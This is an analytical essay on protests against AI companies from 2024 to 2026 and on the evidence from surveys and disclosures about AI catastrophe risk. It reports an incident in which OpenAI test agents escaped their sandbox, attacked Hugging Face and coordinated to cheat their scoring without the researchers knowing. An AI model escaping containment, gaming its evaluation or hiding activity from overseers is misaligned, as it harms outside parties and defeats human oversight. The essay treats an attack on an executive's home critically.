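The findings about regimes apply least to a small protest against a company. Peaceful uprisings win when huge numbers of people take part and soldiers refuse orders, and a handful of protesters with a chain can't bring about either. The nearest equivalent would be many of the company's engineers refusing to work on the system. Threats and attacks would probably make that less likely, though this is a guess.

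Television viewers who saw police beat peaceful civil rights marchers were seeing an example of the injustice the marchers opposed. The police who cut the chain at OpenAI's door had offered the protesters a place on the pavement, and viewers can't learn from pictures of that whether AI is dangerous. Voters could also punish a politician who defended segregation, but they can't vote out an AI company's chief executive.

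Climate protest is the closest match to AI protest, since both concern future harm from lawful businesses. But most British people already believed that climate change was important, so Just Stop Oil had little room to raise concern about it. AI protesters have more people left to reach, though news coverage may include as little of their argument as it did of Just Stop Oil's. People who look into the protesters' claims will also find experts who reject them.

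Even a protest that won attention, support and a concession from one company might not reduce the danger. If a laboratory paused and its engineers moved to a rival, the same system might appear a few months later. A protester who wants a law that covers every company needs public support more than she needs to stop work at one office, so she has good reason to avoid tactics that people hate.

The case for violence has the least evidence behind it. The historical studies cover riots and armed campaigns, and the experiments cover vandalism and stone-throwing, so none of them shows what effect an attack on an AI researcher would have. The closest evidence mostly suggests that violence reduces support for a cause.

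## Expert surveys and company disclosures on the danger of frontier AI

Someone who calls AI dangerous may mean that the risk is serious enough for the public to decide what to do about it, that it is large, or that it is close. They may also mean that the world would be safer if one company stopped, or that a particular person there is to blame. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the woman outside the AI company relies on more of these claims as her actions become more forceful.

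| Claim | Sit-in to demand a public hearing | Blockade meant to halt the work | Force against an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk deserves a public decision | Needed | Not enough | Not enough |
| The risk is large | Only that it isn't negligible | Needed | Needed |
| The risk is near | Only that the public should decide soon | Needed | Needed |
| The risk would fall if this company stopped | Not needed | Needed | Needed, and harming this person must help to stop it |
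| This employee is responsible for the risk | Not needed | Not needed, though it affects who can fairly bear the burden | Needed |

An attacker who relied on a lesser-evil justification would not need the last claim, but she would need much better evidence for the others.

### Whether the public should decide

Some of the best evidence for a public decision comes from the companies. When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that SpaceX listed its own risks in 38 pages.

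A filing like this is weak evidence of how probable a disaster is, because companies must disclose risks to investors and their lawyers have good reason to include remote ones. Anthropic's 93 pages also cover ordinary problems such as losing key staff. But a company that warns its investors about an existential risk has little ground to object when the public wants a say, even if its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exaggerates the dangers to promote the business, as some people in Silicon Valley claim. In *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei told CBS News that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions.

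The companies have also had accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, the two organisations found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and how to cheat it. The researchers running the test didn't know about the break-in while it was happening, according to Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Other developers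 then disclosed similar incidents.

Unlike a forecast, the incident has already happened, and people who doubt that AI will ever threaten humanity can still be alarmed by it. A leading company failed to contain its own systems, and an outside company was harmed. However, to predict a catastrophe from a break-in during a test, one has to assume that future agents will be much more capable, that they will pursue something worse than a good score, and that nobody will stop them. The incident is a good reason to inspect the company, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

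Sceptics can accept this first claim too. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, dismisses warnings of extinction and argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also doubts the potential of language models but has long called for stricter regulation of AI.

How much risk to accept is partly a question of values, on which experts have no special authority. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports an Institute for Security and Technology survey of American national security professionals, most of whom put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey, so the result calls for some caution.

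Protesters who say that nobody is paying attention have had a weaker case since September 2026. That month an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives", and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower development. Protesters can still reply that newspaper coverage and executives' promises are no substitute for a public decision.

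### How large the risk is

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading academic venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. They estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question from the 2023 round. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was 18.3 per cent, because some people gave very high numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least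 10 per cent.

That last figure, 51 per cent, is a share of researchers, not the probability of disaster. If ten weather forecasters each put the chance of rain at 10 per cent, all of them think rain is possible, but it will probably stay dry. Weather forecasters can also check their predictions against thousands of past days, while nobody can do this for predictions of human extinction. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thinks a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", but he adds that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

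The researchers' other answers are a reason for caution. They gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the same chance that machines could take over every occupation only by 2098. These sound like almost the same event, and the survey team can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Wording seems to matter less for the extinction question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group randomly assigned respondents to different versions of it in 2023, and every version had a median of 5 or 10 per cent. This makes the result less likely to be due to phrasing, but researchers could still be consistently wrong.

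The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. When Katja Grace summarised the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey. The response rate was 15 per cent then and has since fallen. On the other hand, researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used. Self-selection was extreme at a public event at Harvard about AI risk, where the median answer to a similar question was between 40 and 60 per cent. A protester who asks people at a rally will get a similarly skewed sample.

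*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The models' answers resemble the researchers', but they aren't an independent second opinion, because the models were trained on human writing that probably included reports of earlier surveys.

Two other projects asked about different disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of its expert panel, LEAP, from May and June 2026. In an earlier round, *Wave 2* (2025), fewer than a quarter of the panel's 277 experts were computer scientists, and the rest worked in economics, industry and policy research. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts rate risks anonymously, see one another's reasoning and then revise their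 ratings.

| Who answered | What counted as a disaster | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 10% |
| Expert panel, May to June 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
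| 272 experts, late 2025 | More than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion lost, or damage to civilisation that is hard to measure | Five years | Above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk |

The 10 per cent figure appears in every row but means something different each time. A loss of $100 billion would be about five times the cybercrime losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025, which is serious but far short of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even the collapse of civilisation would not imply extinction, because something would still have to kill the survivors. The Forecasting Research Institute's 10 per cent applies only if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. To get an overall estimate, a protester would also need to know how likely AI is to reach that level by then.

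People also use "doom" loosely. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* explains that this included severe misuse and the destabilising of society, so it is wrong to quote him as predicting a 25 per cent chance of extinction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects to such estimates in general because they sound scientific but have no data behind them. This is a good reason not to treat them as measurements in a formula, but it doesn't show that the risk is tiny, since a low estimate is just as hard to support without data.

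Informed people can also study the same arguments and still disagree widely. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project that brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI. After they had worked together, the concerned group put the risk from AI at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

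### How near the risk is

Warnings from inside the industry became much more urgent in September 2026. The head of alignment science at Anthropic, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that he saw a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet.

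The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute were much less alarmed about the next few years. Even if progress is rapid, the median expert gave a 1 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. If progress is slow, the chance by 2030 is 0.08 per cent. The two sets of warnings are partly about different events, because a swarm could take over the internet without killing a tenth of humanity. The survey also closed on 10 June, so the experts hadn't heard about the attack on Hugging Face.

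According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a more recent poll by the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in early October 2026 whether an AI system that could improve itself might become a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30 per cent found this very plausible and another 33 per cent somewhat plausible. The sample is small, and "plausible" could mean a probability anywhere from 2 to 60 per cent.

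The expected date of a disaster matters mainly because it determines whether lawful methods have time to work. On the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, about nine-tenths of the risk this century comes after 2030 even if progress is rapid, which leaves years for legislation, lawsuits and elections. A protester could fairly reply that the crucial decisions may come long before the disaster. This is a good reason to demand a decision soon, but someone who wants to use force has to show that the decision is too close for anything else to work, and the available forecasts don't support that.

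Dates also change when people repeat them. Shendruk changes the Anthropic researcher's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which cuts the time by more than half, even though she is trying to calm her readers.

### Whether stopping one company would help

In its survey, AI Impacts asked researchers what *global* pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Thirty-four per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. Researchers who want everyone to slow down may still think it useless, or even harmful, for one company to slow down alone.

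Some of the strongest advocates of a halt think it has to include everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that avoiding extinction would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. One expert told CNA, in *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), that reaching such an agreement could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

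Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about half, thinks the companies exaggerate the need for coordination and could simply stop. His view supports protesters who ask a company to stop more than people who try to force it to. A company that stopped voluntarily and explained why might persuade governments and rivals to follow, but one that lost its equipment to saboteurs would probably replace it.

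The median estimate of 10 per cent happens to match the risk in Shaw's button example, but there one person posed the whole risk, whereas the survey covers every developer and sets no time limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company's withdrawal would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9.5 per cent because its rivals would do most of its work instead. Half a percentage point would still matter a great deal if everyone's life were at stake. But if the company that withdrew was more careful than its rivals, the risk could rise to 10.5 per cent. A protester would need to know which outcome is more likely before forcing a halt.

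### What an employee is responsible for

None of these estimates can show that a particular person is responsible for the danger. The Delphi panel came closest to addressing responsibility. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, the study's own summary, reports that the experts thought AI developers and people involved in governance were the most responsible for *reducing* the risks. That finding bears on what companies and governments should do next, but it doesn't show that any individual has lost the right not to be harmed.

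Employees' statements are a poor guide too. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom spoke openly about extinction. Palisade admits the sample isn't representative, since it found people through its contacts and safety researchers are over-represented. One researcher who put the risk at 10 per cent or more said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced it. Another said people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

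Although Otsuka ties liability to awareness of danger, an employee who publicly says that AI could kill everyone isn't necessarily more liable than a colleague who has never thought about it, because he may not believe that his own work adds to the danger. If a safety researcher's work makes a disaster less likely, he isn't contributing to the threat, and outsiders can rarely tell from an interview whether it does. Treating public warnings as confessions would also give employees a reason to keep quiet.

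## Blockades, occupations and hunger strikes at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, people who fear AI have marched past AI companies' offices, fasted outside them, sat down in their doorways and chained their doors shut. In April 2026 someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nearly all the protesters acted openly and hurt nobody, but they justified their actions with very different claims about AI, some much easier to support than others.

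### Blocked doors at OpenAI

Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner founded Stop AI in 2024 after splitting from PauseAI, a campaign that Joep Meindertsma started in the Netherlands in 2023 to halt the development of the most dangerous AI. According to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, the two men wanted to break the law in protest, which PauseAI forbids. "I kicked them out," says Holly Elmore, who runs a separate American organisation, PauseAI US. Stop AI's members began blocking entrances at OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2024, and the blockade of February 2025 led to Wynd Kaufmyn's conviction.

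PauseAI and Stop AI feared much the same disaster but disagreed about which tactics it justified. Elmore describes her work, including demonstrating on Capitol Hill and meeting members of Congress, as "democratic change through democratic means". Morgan (2026), who interviewed several activists, quotes Stop AI's website, which says nonviolent movements can win quickly "when a large enough group of people cooperate towards a common goal". Historical data on large peaceful campaigns partly support that claim, but Stop AI is tiny. About 20 members came to its press conference on the day Kaufmyn's trial opened, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that attended.

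Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental tasks. OpenAI can't grant that, because it would take an agreement between governments. Blocking OpenAI's doors could therefore help mainly by drawing attention to the demand.

The group's early slogans claimed more than was needed to get attention. One banner read "AI Will Kill Us All". A protester who wants the public to decide about a risk only has to say that AI *might* kill us all. Most of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey gave that at least some probability, but hardly any of them predict that it will happen.

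The slogans later became milder. Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, in autumn 2025, and began to talk more about jobs, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hall said that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down", and Kaufmyn told Morgan that she didn't want the message to be "all doom". They changed the message because they thought it would work better, not because they had changed their minds about the evidence. The new claims are also easier to defend.

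Repeated protests need more justification than a single one. Goldman reports that the county jail booked Reichstadter in early December 2025 for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

### Hunger strikes and a march

On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and stopped eating. He had left Stop AI the month before, after internal disputes. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025) reports that he lived on water, electrolytes and multivitamins. He delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to stop developing the technology and do all he could to end the race to build it. He also wanted Amodei to meet him and acknowledge the danger. Amodei did not reply, and after 30 days Reichstadter ended the strike because, he said, his "body was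 beginning to shut down".

His argument relied mainly on other people's authority. "Experts are warning us" that the race puts everyone's lives at risk, he wrote, and "Let us take these warnings seriously." He left out the experts who think the warnings are wrong. Still, this was enough evidence to ask for a meeting, because Amodei was free to refuse, and a person can make almost any request on weak evidence if the other person can say no.

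A hunger strike puts some pressure on those who refuse its demands, which is why Gandhi thought some hunger strikes were coercive. If Reichstadter had died, people inside the building might have blamed themselves, even if they had good reasons for turning him down. His suffering is also weak evidence about AI. In 2022 he fasted for two weeks over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington over abortion rights. This record makes his sincerity hard to doubt, but it suggests that he is unusually willing to suffer for any cause he believes in.

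Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a similar fast outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters a few days later, but he asked for much less. He wanted Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, to say publicly that it would release no more frontier models if the other leading laboratories also stopped. Dazed reports that Trazzi had looked for something Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to". The condition also made his demand easier to defend. Reichstadter's demand that Anthropic stop makes most sense if the world would be safer without Anthropic in the race, which is hard to show, whereas Trazzi had to show only that everyone would be safer if all the companies stopped together.

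DeepMind didn't respond to the protest either, and Trazzi ended his fast before Reichstadter did.

Some people who shared the strikers' fears thought the fasts were a mistake. On AI risk forums, one commenter said that anyone risking their life should first work out carefully whether it would help, and thought these strikers hadn't. Another replied that people were too quick to call hunger strikes useless. Bryan bases the duty to check one's beliefs on what protesters owe the people they burden, so it does not quite cover hunger strikers, who mostly burden themselves. But they have at least as much reason to check as someone who blocks a road, since they could die if they are mistaken.

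The largest protest of this period before autumn 2026 was legal. In March 2026, nearly 200 people gathered outside Anthropic, then marched to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, asking each company to commit to a pause. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* quotes Trazzi, one of the organisers, who said that AI able to automate AI research could lead to human extinction and that the laboratories' own chief executives "[say] the risk is real". He called the march the biggest AI safety protest in American history so far. Reichstadter, who had earlier fasted for 30 days and blocked doors, also took part.

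### Threats and an attack

Two episodes involved violence or the fear of it. The accounts of both come from police, activists and reporters, not from a court's findings.

In November 2025, Kirchner quarrelled with Hall about Stop AI's direction and its money. Hall says Kirchner hit him and told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, Stop AI expelled him, and he disappeared. Callers told the police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and murder people, and OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place. Members of Stop AI, one of whom had called the police as a precaution, say they knew of no specific threat. Nobody in the group had seen him by the time of Kaufmyn's trial. Friends describe Kirchner, who was 27, as depressed and terrified that AI would hurt his sister, so it would be unfair to treat him as someone who calmly reasoned his way to violence.

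On 10 April 2026, someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. Goldman reports that a 20-year-old man allegedly did this, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and made threats. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its public forum over two years, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that "it's time to actually act", which could also refer to lawful action such as calling a senator. Stop AI said he had asked on its own forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

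Whoever attacked the house can't plausibly claim that milder means had run out, since Elmore was on her way to Washington that week for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. The attack also endangered everyone in or near the house, including anyone with no connection to OpenAI. Even someone certain that AI will cause a catastrophe would have to explain how harming Altman could prevent it, when OpenAI could appoint another chief executive and its rivals would carry on.

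Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows both groups critically, thinks the warnings are partly to blame. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but told Goldman that when prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, "it should not be surprising when someone is driven to extreme action", particularly if he is young and anxious. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, replies that it is too easy to confuse people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology. He would rather engage with such groups than dismiss them, because ignoring their concerns can breed resentment.

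A true warning could frighten someone as badly as a false one, so Weiss-Blatt's argument does not show that the warnings are wrong, but it does give the people who issue them a good reason to be exact. Someone who hears that everyone will die within two years, and hears nothing about the experts who disagree, misses two of the best reasons against violence, which are that the danger is disputed and that there may be time for laws and elections to deal with it. After Kirchner disappeared, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, publicly asked people to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027.

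Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks nonviolent organising is even more important now because it gives people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible, but telling members that the emergency justifies breaking the law might also lead a few of them to consider whether it justifies violence. Two episodes are too few to show which effect is stronger.

### Students in OpenAI's lobby

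On 10 August 2026, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of OpenAI's new lobbying office, a few blocks from the White House. They unfurled a banner that read "Stop Stealing Our Future", and some held signs saying "OpenAI bought my Senator". Police arrested 13 of them after two hours. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a police report that lists the offence as unlawful entry. The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, organised the protest with QuitGPT, an anti-AI group.

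The protesters' stated reasons had little to do with extinction. Raya Gupta, a student organiser, said that her generation had no guarantee of jobs after college, clean drinking water, or any political power while "our elections keep getting bought by Big Tech". Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, reports that a campaign committee supporting the AI industry expected to spend $200 million on that autumn's elections, and that OpenAI had lobbied to stop American states from writing their own AI rules. Aru Shiney-Ajay, Sunrise's director, called the industry's spending "legalized bribes". The protest was part of a campaign in more than 20 states to make elected officials "Dump Big Tech".

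The students' case didn't depend on a forecast of catastrophe, so a person who thinks superintelligence is science fiction could have joined them. Anyone can look up political donations, and a town can measure how much water a data centre uses. The effect on jobs is more uncertain, but economists can study it as it happens. Even so, "OpenAI bought my Senator" claims more than the donations show, because spending on an election doesn't prove that a particular senator changed a vote in return.

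The students' complaint about money also fits Markovits's account, in which disobedience tries to repair a failure in how a democracy makes decisions. They protested at an office that exists to influence politicians, and for two hours they mostly inconvenienced people using its lobby. The obvious milder remedy was the election, less than three months away. The students could reply that money was distorting the election itself. That gives them a reason to draw attention to the spending before people voted, though the campaign's legal protests in other states could do that too.

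Four days later, demonstrators in hot pink "AI agent" vests carried balloons into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". The protest drew national attention (Bishop, 2026, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*). The vests and song apparently referred to the agents that had escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July. The protesters needed very little evidence to justify their action, because the escape had already happened and singing does little harm.

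### The day Anthropic went public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in the largest stock market debut on record. Stop AI had protested outside the company's headquarters two days earlier. Members sang about privacy, and some worried about an AI bubble bursting, according to KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026). More than 100 people came on the day trading began.

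The first event was a legal rally calling for a ban on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and build their own successors without human involvement. The speakers included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* reports that Coxon wanted Anthropic to lobby governments and work with its rivals to bring about the ban, and that he thought the company was one of the few organisations that might achieve recursive self-improvement by 2027.

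At noon Stop AI took over. Dozens of people sat or stood in the doorway, and private security guards failed to persuade them to leave, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). At about 2:30 p.m. the police arrested four people, including Reichstadter. According to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, the police acted at the request of the building's owner, took the four to a station and released them with citations. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, describes officers dragging one protester away while the crowd, much smaller by then, chanted "Stop AI!" In New York, police arrested other protesters outside the Nasdaq exchange.

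The sit-in burdened people for about two and a half hours. The reports don't say how many people it kept out, or whether staff used another door. It did burden the landlord, who asked for the arrests and had not designed any AI system.

Because the legal rally had taken place at the same address that morning, the sit-in needed to achieve something the rally couldn't. The arrests brought extra attention. They came first in the headlines of both KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) and Focal News' article. Unlike much of the British coverage of Just Stop Oil, both articles also explained what the protesters wanted. But the rally would probably have made the news anyway, because it had well-known speakers, a record-breaking share sale and a resignation from inside the company. The case for the sit-in is therefore weaker than it would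 have been on an ordinary day.

Tadepalli, who attended the rally, thought it was too gentle. In *The pro-Anthropic protest* (2026), he complains that some signs made inside jokes and that one, "You said you wouldn't push the frontier", scolded the company like a disappointed friend. After shouting "shut it down!" to cheers, one speaker quickly took the microphone back to explain that "it" meant recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli thinks such hesitation hides the urgency from the public.

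He may be right about the effect on a passing reporter. But the speaker had good reason to make the correction, because the case for banning one kind of research is different from the case for closing a company, and a listener might not have known which the crowd was cheering. The sign that appealed to Anthropic's promises was also an attempt to persuade its staff, who could see it from the windows and knew what the company had said.

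### A hunger strike with eight ways out

On 23 November, four days after the sit-in, a 22-year-old named Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the same building. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he listed eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them came about. Four concern AI policy:

- Anthropic puts a warning on all its products under the heading "AI might kill everyone".
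- Anthropic halts all its AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.
- Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI development.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement in the United States.

The other four are that he finds a better use for his time, someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions, civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours, and his health falls below limits he has set.

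Anthropic could end the strike by meeting any one condition, the mildest of which is the warning. That demand requires much less evidence than the others. Anthropic had already told investors that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks, and there seems to be little reason to tell its customers less. Callender also wants the warning to mention the Hugging Face attack and to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all resist being shut down. The attack is documented, but the prediction about future systems is more speculative.

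The demand that Anthropic stop everything and spend most of its money on lobbying is far harder to defend because, like Reichstadter's demand, it assumes the world would be safer without Anthropic in the AI race.

Callender says openly that he wants to apply pressure. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quotes him as saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if his strike had to last more than 40 days. In Dworkin's terms this is a non-persuasive strategy, though it targets a company rather than a decision that voters made. Callender also asked Californians to call their governor to request a special session of the legislature, which is ordinary politics.

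The conditions suggest he has thought about when to stop, which many protesters don't do. No condition is clearly a test result that would persuade him the danger is smaller than he feared, although a better theory of how agents decide might persuade him.

A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) describes several others sitting with him at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that he was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day. Extra strikers make a protest more newsworthy, but each takes on the same risk, and some may join out of loyalty without having checked the argument.

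### The protests side by side

All seven protests in the table were open, in the sense that the participants showed their faces and explained themselves.

| Protest | Who bore the burden | What they demanded, and of whom | Milder means that remained | Main claims about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI, 2024–25 | People who needed the doors, with some danger in a fire if a door was chained | A permanent international ban, which only governments can grant | Protest on the pavement, lobbying | AI will or may kill everyone |
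| Reichstadter's hunger strike at Anthropic, September 2025 | Himself, and perhaps distressed staff | Amodei should stop the work and help end the race | Letters, a vigil, a march | Experts warn that the race endangers everyone |
| Trazzi's hunger strike at DeepMind, September 2025 | Himself, and perhaps distressed staff | Hassabis should promise to stop if the others do | Letters, a vigil, a march | The same, but not that one company's halt would help |
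| March past three companies, March 2026 | Other people using the streets, briefly | The companies should commit to a pause | It was itself a mild means | Self-improving AI could cause extinction |
| Occupation of OpenAI's Washington lobby, August 2026 | People using the lobby for two hours | Elected officials should "Dump Big Tech" | Rallies, the coming elections | AI threatens jobs and water, and its makers buy influence |
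| Sit-in at Anthropic, November 2026 | People using the entrance for about two and a half hours, and the landlord | An end to the development of advanced AI, or laws to control it | The legal rally that morning | Recursive self-improvement is dangerous and may be close |
| Callender's hunger strike at Anthropic, from November 2026 | Himself, fellow strikers, perhaps distressed staff | Any one of eight conditions, of which a product warning is the easiest for Anthropic to meet | A vigil without fasting, calls to the governor | AI might kill everyone |

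The hunger strikers and the students are the easiest to defend, the strikers because they took most of the risk themselves and the students because other people can check their claims now. Stop AI's blockades are the hardest to defend, because they burdened people at the entrance while demanding something that nobody inside the building could grant.

### Stopping a threat or raising an alarm

Protesters at the Anthropic sit-in gave different reasons for it. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who was blocking the entrance, told reporters that the technology "is already out of control, so we have to stop it", and called the building "a crime scene". Reichstadter said through a megaphone that collective action could "end this development" and that this was "the first step". Other protesters told KTVU that they wanted to raise awareness and hoped the new Congress would agree on some regulation.

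A protester who sits in a doorway for two and a half hours and says she is stopping an imminent threat needs more justification than one who does the same and says she is raising an alarm. Both disrupt the staff and the landlord equally, but the first also has to show that the danger is close and that sitting in the doorway will reduce it.

Sorgen has some evidence for her claim. The July attack showed that one company could temporarily lose control of its agents. Anthropic had told investors that its technology had passed a threshold at which it must take precautions against recursive self-improvement, and the research group METR found that AI was already speeding up the company's research. Still, OpenAI eventually contained the agents, and a company can need precautions without having lost control. Her claim is weakest where it concerns the act, because AI agents keep running in data centres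 while people sit in front of an office.

The protester may have meant that the sit-in would help stop the work by arousing the public, as Reichstadter's phrase "the first step" suggests. If so, she was raising an alarm and needs only the evidence that this requires. Whether she describes her aim as raising an alarm or stopping a threat still matters, because it affects what she will do next. Someone who wanted to raise an alarm has succeeded once the public has heard it and decided. But if she wanted to stop a threat and the company carries on, she has a reason to try something stronger the following week, and she would need better evidence to justify it.

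### What supporters and critics say

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, runs Evitable, a non-profit that warns about AI risk. Before Kaufmyn's trial, he urged people to take nonviolent direct action immediately. "Essentially, these companies have put a gun to all of our heads," he said, adding that everyone else was expected to "lie down and take it".

Krueger uses the image of a gun to the head, the standard case for defensive force, to argue for nonviolence. Taken literally, the comparison would justify violence, because people may use it against a gunman when nothing milder will stop him. The comparison is also inaccurate, since a gunman is easy to identify, his victim can see the weapon, and disarming him ends the danger. It works better as a complaint about being put at risk without consent.

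Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who testified for Kaufmyn, directs the same complaint at governments. In February 2026 he told the news agency AFP that letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was "a total dereliction of duty". On this view the natural remedy is regulation. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, similarly called outside Anthropic in November for governments to forbid companies from developing technology that the companies themselves say will endanger everyone. Neither statement implies that people should blockade companies, though a protester could cite both as reasons to demand a public hearing.

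After Kaufmyn's conviction, Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, complained about the danger to public safety. That is a fair objection to chaining a door, but it is weaker against people sitting in a doorway and does not apply to hunger strikers on the pavement.

The companies have mostly not responded to the protesters. Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded to the hunger strikes of 2025, and Anthropic didn't immediately answer reporters' questions about the protests of November 2026. Anthropic has addressed the protesters' argument in its publications, however. It says on its website that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". In its prospectus, it conceded that letting AI systems design their successors unsupervised would not be safe, and discussed new policies "to keep humans in control of frontier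 model development".

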